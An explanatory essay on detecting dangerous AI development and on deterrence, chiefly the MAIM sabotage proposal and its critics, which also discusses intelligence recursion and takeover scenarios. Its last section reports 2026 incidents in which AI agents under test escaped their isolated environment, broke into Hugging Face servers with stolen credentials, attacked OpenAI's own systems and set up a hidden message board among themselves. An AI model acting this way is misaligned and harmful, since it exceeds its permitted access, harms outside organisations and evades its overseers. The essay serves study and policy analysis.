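# Detecting Dangerous AI Development from Outside and the Case for Deterrence

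## What deterrence requires of detection

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening consequences for whoever commits it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, describes two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the act so likely to fail that an opponent sees no point in trying. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty that would leave the offender worse off even if the act succeeds.

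Deterrence-based governance of artificial intelligence uses threats to discourage the development of dangerous AI systems. A rival state, a group of treaty partners or a regulator threatens whoever develops them with sabotage, sanctions, a fine or the end of an agreement. The most discussed example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the dangers of AI development as loss of human control over the systems, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and the entrenchment of authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher think the present course is likely to end in human extinction. Readers who doubt this may still want to know whether such threats could work.

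Developers produce an AI model's behaviour through a training run, the computation that creates a model or improves it further, rather than writing it line by line. The computing power used is called compute and is measured in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). The most advanced runs need many thousands of specialised chips. The computers involved usually keep logs of what each account did and when.

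### From the act to the response

A threat needs a red line, which is the stated or understood act that triggers the response. *Understanding Deterrence* (2020) lists three essential conditions for success. One is clarity about what the deterrer forbids and what will follow if the aggressor does it. The others are the strength of the aggressor's motive and the deterrer's ability and will to carry out the threat.

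*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example of a red line for AI. Under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, neither side may carry out a training run above a set amount of compute unless it declares the run in advance and lets monitors follow it. If one side starts such a run in secret, the other must first notice unusual activity, perhaps from a new building, a jump in power use or a large purchase of chips. It must then recognise the activity as the forbidden kind, which is harder, because the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research or intelligence work. Detection covers both steps, so a satellite photograph of a busy data centre is not enough.

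Some responses also require attribution, which means establishing who is responsible. A state that knows which building houses the run could cut off the building's power without knowing who ordered the work, but it would need to know who was responsible to impose a fine or a sanction. Daley distinguishes the problem of detecting a clandestine cluster from the problem of accounting and attribution when a run is spread across several firms or countries. He also identifies a separate problem. If developers learn to train more efficiently, a run that stays under the limit may produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent, and monitors would find no violation.

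Finally, the deterrer must respond within the warning time, the interval between detecting a forbidden project and the point when it can no longer be stopped. For AI, that point may come abruptly, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy. Monitoring provides what Daley calls "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

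Arms-control scholars recognised the gap between detecting a violation and responding to it long before data centres became a concern. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless he feared consequences that outweighed his gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's argument from a year later that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

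### When a threat outweighs a gain

The usual way to put numbers on this comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

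where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility function. For someone who is indifferent to risk, and so cares only about averages, this reduces to Y − p × f. Write G for the gain, the amount by which Y exceeds the best lawful alternative. The threat then deters when

p × f > G

In words, the chance of detection and response, times the cost imposed, must exceed the gain.

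If a forbidden project would bring a gain of 100 and the threatened penalty is 300, the threat deters only when the chance of incurring the penalty is above one third. At a chance of one quarter, the expected penalty is 75, so the offender still gains 25 on average. At one half, the expected penalty is 150, so the offender loses 50 on average.

Every step from noticing a project to responding to it has to succeed, so p can be low even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose the deterrer notices three quarters of forbidden projects, recognises three quarters of those as forbidden, traces three quarters of those to a culprit and responds in time to three quarters of the projects it traces. It then responds in time to about 32 per cent of all forbidden projects, just short of the third that the example requires. If the response does not depend on identifying a culprit, the figure rises to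 42 per cent, and the same threat is enough to deter.

In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even when caught. If the response also takes the gain away, the offender loses 300 when caught and wins 100 only when not caught, so a chance of being caught above one quarter is enough to deter. But a response that only takes the gain away is weak, since the offender risks nothing by trying. Roberts recounts that Iklé made this complaint about "restorative" measures, military steps that merely bring back the situation before the agreement. Iklé described the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Denial therefore depends on how much the attempt costs. If a project costs 40 and would bring in 100, a chance above 60 per cent that someone will wreck it is enough to deter.

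On Becker's arithmetic, a deterrer with poor detection can compensate by threatening a worse punishment. Halving the probability of punishment, p, and doubling its severity, f, leaves p × f unchanged and saves money on police and courts, so the cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk combines a tiny probability with an enormous punishment. People with experience of the courts tend to say that the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. Becker shows that this would be true of offenders who like risk, and he cites studies of seven American felonies in which the probability usually had the larger effect. Criminals are a poor guide to how governments behave, though, and the more serious obstacle for states is practical. With a one per cent chance of detection, deterring a gain of 100 takes a penalty above 10,000, and a state would have to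 persuade its rival that it would impose such a penalty and bear any retaliation.

A fixed penalty, however large, also fails to deter an offender who sees the gain as unlimited. If the gain in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, even certain punishment at 300 is not enough. A government might believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would hold a lasting advantage over every other, and could then value that advantage at almost any figure. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead did confer such an advantage, the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring. The penalty has to outweigh the gain as the people deciding see it, so whether they hold this belief matters more here than whether it is correct.

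Punishment is of little use against an opponent of that kind, which leaves denial, and denial depends entirely on timing. Suppose that monitors eventually discover 90 per cent of forbidden runs, but only a third of those before the run is over. If the threat is to stop runs, the relevant detection probability, p, is 30 per cent. Late discoveries can still support a punishment, unless the new model has made its owner strong enough to withstand it.

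### Misses and false alarms

A deterrer can miss a forbidden act, or it can raise a false alarm by mistaking a permitted act for a forbidden one. Most discussion of secret AI projects concerns misses, but a deterrer has to worry about both errors, because with the same evidence it can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa.

In a hypothetical case, an agency watches 200 data centres, four of which host forbidden runs, and scores each site on its power use, chip purchases and construction. Forbidden runs tend to score high, but so do some large commercial projects. If the agency acts on weak evidence, it might catch all four offenders but accuse 30 innocent operators; if it insists on strong evidence, it might accuse only one innocent operator but catch just one offender. Because the scores overlap, lowering the threshold for action catches more offenders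 but also leads to more false accusations. To reduce both errors at once, the agency needs evidence that separates the two groups better.

False alarms also weaken the threat, which is easy to overlook. Becker's formula has no term for punishing people who did nothing. Add one, and let q be the chance that someone who keeps the rule suffers the punishment anyway. Keeping the rule now has an expected cost of q × f, and the condition becomes

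(p − q) × f > G

With the same gain of 100 and penalty of 300, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the chance of catching a real offender needed for deterrence from 33 to 43 per cent. If the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to be punished, no punishment deters, however severe, because following the rule doesn't reduce the risk of punishment. When the response is sabotage, a false alarm also leads to an attack on someone who followed the rule.

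In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model bargaining between two states and assume that monitoring may miss an arms programme but never reports one that does not exist. That assumption would be hard to defend for data centres, where permitted and forbidden work can run on identical chips. Engineers can estimate the rates of missed programmes and false alarms, but, as Daley points out, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable.

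### Who threatens whom

A state that threatens another without any agreement between them has to rely on spies and on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and signals interception). It can act on its own judgement of the evidence, but the observed state owes it no explanation and will usually try to mislead it.

Treaty partners have agreed on what is forbidden. They may also have agreed on verification, in which the inspected party helps others check its compliance, for example by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or handing over records. A violator risks losing the agreement and facing whatever penalties the other parties can organise, but organising them is difficult. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states cared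 little about Iraq. The evidence also has to convince governments that did not collect it. After the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, it failed to persuade critics that the plant was involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that other governments must find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

A regulator is in a much stronger position when the developer is in its own country. The law can require the company to keep logs, hand them over and admit auditors, and a registered company is easy to locate and fine. But the regulator's authority stops at the border. An agreement between states would still need national regulators. In Daley's example, national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce the records that an international body then examines.

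What an observer can detect also depends on their access to the developer. An employee or auditor inside the developer can read the logs and ask what a run is for. Outsiders have only external traces, such as a building, its power use, purchases of chips, or records on another party's computers. An observer's formal relationship to the developer doesn't determine their access. A hostile government with an agent on the staff has inside access, while a regulator without the power to demand documents may know no more than a journalist.

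### What visibility does to the parties

The argument for more visibility is that it lets a deterrer tie its threat to what a rival does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models military investments that would cause a large and rapid shift of power between states. In the model, peace prevails when such investments are perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from making them. When investments can stay undetected, a state may be tempted to complete one before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the investment exists. Barnett and Scher similarly doubt that mutual threats of sabotage over AI would be stable without a high degree of visibility into AI projects. In 2025 they judged such visibility likely, because advanced training requires thousands of chips, but warned that this could change.

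Information that proves compliance can also help an attacker. To show that its military bases hold no forbidden weapons, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that this makes them possible targets in a later war. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare, since in some cases no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other. In one of their cases, Iraq after the Gulf War, they argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to try to overthrow him, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. For a data centre, the equivalent secrets would include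 how quickly a state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

How far Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result applies to AI depends on whether the threat of attack can outweigh the gain from the project. If it can, no government will start a project that its rival can see. If a government goes ahead anyway because it sees the prize as unlimited, its rival can see where the project is and how long it has to stop it, and so has a reason to attack while there is still time. A government that foresees this has a strong reason to hide the project or make its purpose ambiguous. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at Glance, makes the same point about states that intend to alter the balance of power. Concealment weakens the threat by making detection less likely, and it also brings suspicion on sites where nothing forbidden is happening.

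## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning this incentive to attack a rival's project into a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts: stopping the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips, keeping pace with competitors, and deterring other states from seizing AI dominance. They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

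### Why a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. They compare its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If that state kept control of its system, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the system itself would threaten them. Because both outcomes endanger rivals, they expect a rival to disable the project before completion. A government that foresees this has less reason to start.

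In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that promises of good behaviour would not change how rivals respond. Russia, they write, would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use only. They think other states may treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war, and they regard sabotage as self-defence.

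The full name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter a first strike by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. MAIM instead relies mostly on deterrence by denial, with a state sabotaging a rival's project as soon as it sees an imminent threat in it. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

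The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The top step is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, which amount to punishment. A ladder gives the other side chances to back down and lets a government test whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

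Much of the plan depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease" of spying on a rival's AI project and sabotaging it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also describe security at most laboratories as lax, and note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. A rival would watch the project's chips, computing power and buildings, and its scientists' professional activities.

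Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement spying with mutual observation, modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, and later with AI-assisted inspections. The aim is to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. The comparison with Open Skies is loose, because observers in an aircraft can count the bombers on an airfield, but inspectors would have to enter a data centre or obtain the operator's records to learn what it is computing.

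### What a rival would have to notice

Under the proposal, the American and Chinese governments would have to follow each other's most secret work and interpret it correctly. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* gives four reasons to doubt that they can. The essay appeared in August 2025 in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Chips, computing power and data centres may be poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. A better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning more from the same data can matter as much, and none of these is visible by satellite. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. He recommends that agencies also track these innovations, along with talent and energy. Much of that would require sources inside the laboratories.

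Progress may also come in bursts. If a laboratory makes a breakthrough and puts it to use within days, an agency that needs weeks to collect and check its evidence will find out too late. Arnold cites an extreme scenario, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days.

Rivals would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, and more in allied countries such as France. He thinks China has the easier job, because Western laboratories guard their secrets badly and open societies restrict their counter-intelligence services. Leading Chinese firms, by contrast, work closely with a government that can watch its citizens more freely, although some release their models openly, which helps outsiders. If Arnold is right, the threat of sabotage would favour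 China, because Beijing could identify the American projects that worried it while Washington was still guessing about China's. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification can deal with dispersed development in the far future. Arnold replies that the tools do not yet exist and may arrive after the dangerous thresholds have passed.

He also objects that spying can itself cause escalation. A spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress probably has enough to steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the spy came for. Each side will respond with more secrecy, and each has a reason to spread false reports that understate its progress.

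This could lead to both false alarms and missed threats. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials conclude that it is racing ahead and set sabotage plans in motion. In his example of a missed threat, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

When the stakes are this high, a government has reason to tolerate false alarms. Suppose it rates the harm to itself from attacking, including retaliation, at 10 and the harm from a rival's dominance at 1,000, and that the attack is sure to work. Attacking is then better on average whenever the chance that the rival is about to succeed exceeds 1 per cent. If the government attacked each time it accurately estimated that chance at 1 or 2 per cent, nearly all its attacks would hit projects that were not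 about to succeed. Arnold adds that each side knows the other is reasoning this way. A government that expects an attack because its rival suspects it is close to success has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to escalate early or by mistake. But they argue that this doesn't count against MAIM in particular, because any race to superintelligence would produce the same fears. States with weak AI programmes might even prefer open war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. MAIM, they argue, at least adds an escalation ladder, verification measures and talks about thresholds.

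The strength of this reply depends on what governments would do without MAIM. An agreed ladder is better than improvisation if they would attack anyway, but if they would otherwise do nothing, a doctrine that ties sabotage to uncertain evidence creates a new danger. Experts disagree widely about how likely governments are to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme among estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict, and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, at the low extreme. Whichever estimate is right, the reply does not make a secret project easier to recognise. Inspections might help with that, but the rival would first have to let the inspectors in.

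### A red line around automated research

Four months before Arnold, David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), had asked whether the plan meets the ordinary requirements of deterrence. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that favours halting the development of AI smarter than humans. Drawing on works such as *Understanding Deterrence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, Abecassis sets out seven conditions:

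1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterrer credibly has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain the other side could expect.
7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

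He considers MAIM's main fault to be its lack of a clear and effective red line that anyone could monitor. The best candidate is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and produce better AI systems, which continue the work. The present practice of using AI to assist human researchers does not count. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He thinks such a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could both notice and disrupt it.

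A state might reach superintelligence without crossing that line. Hendrycks calls recursion the most credible path, which leaves open other paths, and a developer that kept some people in the process might get there more slowly. Abecassis worries more about how late the line comes. He describes the "breakout" distance between permitted work, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive weapon as extremely short, so a rival that waited for automated research to begin would have almost no margin for error.

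Monitoring is even harder. Developers automate their research gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify a response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this process may already be in its early stages, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents. The building, the chips and the power supply may be the same whether people or AI systems choose the next experiment. An outsider would probably need an informant or the developer's internal records to tell the difference.

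Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models capable of automating AI research rather than at their use, creates other problems. A model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research, so the line would have to cover much ordinary progress. A foreign government would also have to judge models' abilities from a distance, when even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task. Abecassis points out that developers can also improve a finished model considerably with further training and with software that lets it act on its own.

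The remaining problem is communicating the red line. Even a seemingly clear term like "fully automated" is open to dispute, since a laboratory in which people approve one decision in a hundred could deny that it applied. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require precise red lines fixed in advance. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without defining how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct also work without a precise definition. States could begin with a fairly vague line and make it clearer through continuing talks.

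Neither comparison fits well. A blackout across a country is unmistakable, so the only ambiguity is how much damage would trigger a response. With a recursion, the rival may not know whether one has happened at all. When a law uses a word like "reasonable", a court hears both sides before it imposes a penalty. A state that commits sabotage decides the case alone, on secret evidence, and acts before the accused can answer. Vagueness can still make a cautious government stay further from the line, but it also makes it harder for that government to know that it is safe from sabotage.

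The two sides also disagree about whether a rival would have time to respond. Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. But a rival can't respond until it detects the recursion. If a recursion takes six months, and a rival needs three months to recognise it and one more to decide what to do, the rival has two months left to act. If the recursion takes four months, it has no time left. The rival has even less time if the developer can protect its systems against sabotage, or threaten the saboteur, before reaching superintelligence.

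The two sides disagree less about where to draw red lines than their papers' titles suggest. Abecassis proposes earlier ones, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at recursion may come too late, and think that better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line is easier to monitor. But a state that stays behind it gives up much of the commercial and scientific benefit of advanced AI as well as the chance of dominance, so the threat of sabotage has to outweigh a larger gain.

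### Whether a threat can win transparency

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not depend on espionage. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see the rival cross it, and seeing that requires the transparency the threat is supposed to secure.

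Hendrycks and Khoja's solution is to start with what states can already do alone. Espionage lets a state make a rough threat, which gives its rival a reason to accept inspections, and inspections then let the state make a more exact threat. This would work even if the espionage were unreliable. Suppose a state relying only on spies would attack 50 per cent of forbidden projects and 30 per cent of permitted ones. A government that had kept the rule would still face a 30 per cent chance of losing a data centre, and it could reduce that risk by letting inspectors in.

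The threat of sabotage could still push a rival to open its AI projects to inspection, but until it does, the risk of attacking an innocent project is at its highest. The rival also has no reason to open up unless it believes that a state would attack a nuclear power on such weak evidence.

States could also make refusal of inspection the red line, since a refusal is easy to observe. Abecassis considers a similar idea, in which states threaten assets that are not clearly part of a dangerous AI project, or have nothing to do with AI, to force rivals to be transparent. He calls it seemingly unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq also suggests that refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

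The trade-off between transparency and security in arms control is worse under MAIM, because the sites open to inspection are the ones the rival threatens to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and advise states against hardening AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. A government might accept this if its rival were equally exposed. It would have less reason to accept if it thought its own laboratories were already easier to penetrate, as Arnold thinks American ones are. A method of confirming compliance without revealing how a site worked would make the bargain easier, but threatening sabotage does not provide one.

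### Sabotage that passes for an ordinary fault

Covert sabotage is the next step up the ladder after spying. It is attractive because a victim that does not know it was attacked has no reason to retaliate. The AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, a victim cannot reliably identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it does not need to, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whether or not the saboteur can be identified.

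Sabotage can sometimes discourage a developer that doesn't know who is responsible, because a project is less attractive if half of its training runs are expected to fail. But to learn from the failures where the rival's red line is, the developer has to connect them with something it did and believe that they would stop if it stopped. If the fault looks ordinary, the engineers will repair it and start again, having lost time without learning what the rival forbids.

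An example with invented numbers shows how slowly a developer would come to suspect that a rival has a policy of secretly sabotaging forbidden runs. Ordinary faults ruin one run in five, and under such a policy three in five forbidden runs fail. The developer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the policy exists. Because each failure is three times as likely under the policy, the developer should raise its estimate to 25 per cent after one ruined run, 50 per cent after two in a row and 75 per cent after three. If each run lasts four months, reaching 75 per cent takes a year.

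The rival could speed this up by announcing its policy in advance. But ordinary faults would then look suspicious too. A developer that kept the rule would still lose one run in five to such faults and might blame the rival. That would weaken its reason to keep the rule and could provoke retaliation for an attack that never took place.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on sabotage as a form of communication. They write that when talks fail, early escalations can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the victim recognises the attack as deliberate. A state could sabotage a project quietly and then admit it in private, which would send a clear message without humiliating the rival publicly. But the admission would also prompt the victim to look for the weakness and fix it, so the state might not be able to repeat the attack.

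In a contest between two powers, the victim of a plainly deliberate but anonymous attack will guess who did it. If more than two powers are involved, the guess may be wrong. For instance, Russia might sabotage an American project and let the United States blame China. Abecassis leaves third parties out of his analysis, and they weaken the claim that attribution does not matter. Deterrence may work without attribution, but a victim that wants to retaliate or negotiate has to decide who was responsible.

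Secret sabotage can also make war more likely without deterring anything. Rendall and colleagues warn that clandestine cyberattacks could leave a state unaware, as it entered a confrontation, that a rival had already compromised it. Both governments might then expect to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that deeper, AI-assisted monitoring may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. States would then have to choose between tolerating a project and attacking it openly.

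### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Even a perfectly timed act of sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, in which players act as governments and companies, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He calls this a limited sample. An exercise also reflects its designers' assumptions about sabotage, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in reality.

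*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the strategy, raised the more basic objection that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Iklé made the same complaint about measures that merely restore the earlier situation. The commentary also described threats to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive".

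*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by Mazarr, restates the other main points. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack altogether. Mazarr and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other with near paranoia.

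Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, might push it towards safer ones. If it built up its defences and refused every offer to negotiate, other states would have strong evidence of its intentions. The aim is to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

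This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that no state would dare to try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. If each side could slow the other, neither would gain much by racing. The argument about restoration is also somewhat weaker, because a state that spends heavily on a project and its defence loses both investments when sabotage succeeds.

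The number of sites a saboteur would have to reach is harder to settle. Mazarr considers a country's whole AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja consider a project that needs an enormous concentration of hardware. If a recursion ran in a few large buildings, a rival could attack only those, but it would have to know which ones they were. Otherwise it would face Mazarr's problem of having to attack hundreds of sites, or risk hitting the wrong buildings and leaving the dangerous project running.

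### Strategies without a threat of sabotage

Mazarr thinks MAIM describes a world that is unlikely to exist. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. He also expects it to take years to produce practical advantages, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture things. No single moment would then give one country the power to dominate the rest. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to fear such a moment yet.

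He proposes replacing MAIM with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible, invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and society to withstand attacks and accidents. Detection would still be important, but mistakes would be less dangerous. If an agency overestimated a rival's progress, its government might waste money on defence, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead to an attack.

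Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but he also wants the best possible knowledge of AI programmes in China and elsewhere. If both countries followed his advice, each would be trying to see what the other was hiding. He is confident that concealment would not cause panic because he assumes progress will be gradual, but he concedes that a single profound threshold could change how governments behave.

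Reassurance could also make an attack less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence. Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering that a state might build such trust through restraint. A rival deciding whether to attack the United States may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to obtain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival gives each of these a one-half chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5 per cent. If attacking would do the rival a tenth as much harm as the loss it prevented, the rival attacks whenever that chance is above 10 per cent. If reassurance about American intentions lowers the third estimate to one quarter, the combined chance falls to about 6 per cent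 and the rival does not attack, even though it has learned nothing more about the AI project.

Patell and Guest do not think such reassurance would be easy. A government could gain more from using a decisive advantage than it would lose by breaking any promise, and its intentions can change when its leaders change or when it gets close to having such power. They therefore examine measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other states' survival. A rival would want to verify those measures too. It may not even accept that a private company's project is independent of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a British-based AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

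Mueller has moved in a similar direction to Mazarr. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military uses of a rival's AI. The strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress, so it would need no red line around training or research, but it would also do nothing to stop a country from building a system it could not control.

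Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that the threat in MAIM is credible for now. They find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is difficult to count, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could draw different conclusions about who was ahead from the same developments. But they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and capabilities improve rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis. On this view, the threat becomes more credible as the evidence becomes clearer, but the evidence may not be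 clear until little time is left to act.

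## Intrusions by AI agents and the records they left

While developers were testing AI agents in 2026, the agents broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Nobody had ordered these intrusions and no government had threatened to punish them, so they cannot show whether a threat would have worked. But they left records on the victims' and developers' computers, and the dates in those records show how long it took someone to notice each act, recognise what it was and trace it.

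### Hugging Face, 11 to 21 July 2026

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the tests ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

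From 8 July the agents reached the internet through a flaw in a shared internal server that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks, and they found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

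Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, two or three days after it began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and published its account on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not who was running the system or which model it used. It reported the attack to the police.

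OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity on the internal software server, because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. At first nothing connected this with Hugging Face. Then investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion, and said that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

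OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to work out that its own agents were probably behind it. The alert that started its investigation came from the attack on OpenAI. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have sounded, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify them.

### The warnings OpenAI let pass

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the software server to talk to one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

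On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the incident-response leaders did not understand what the message board meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the following day.

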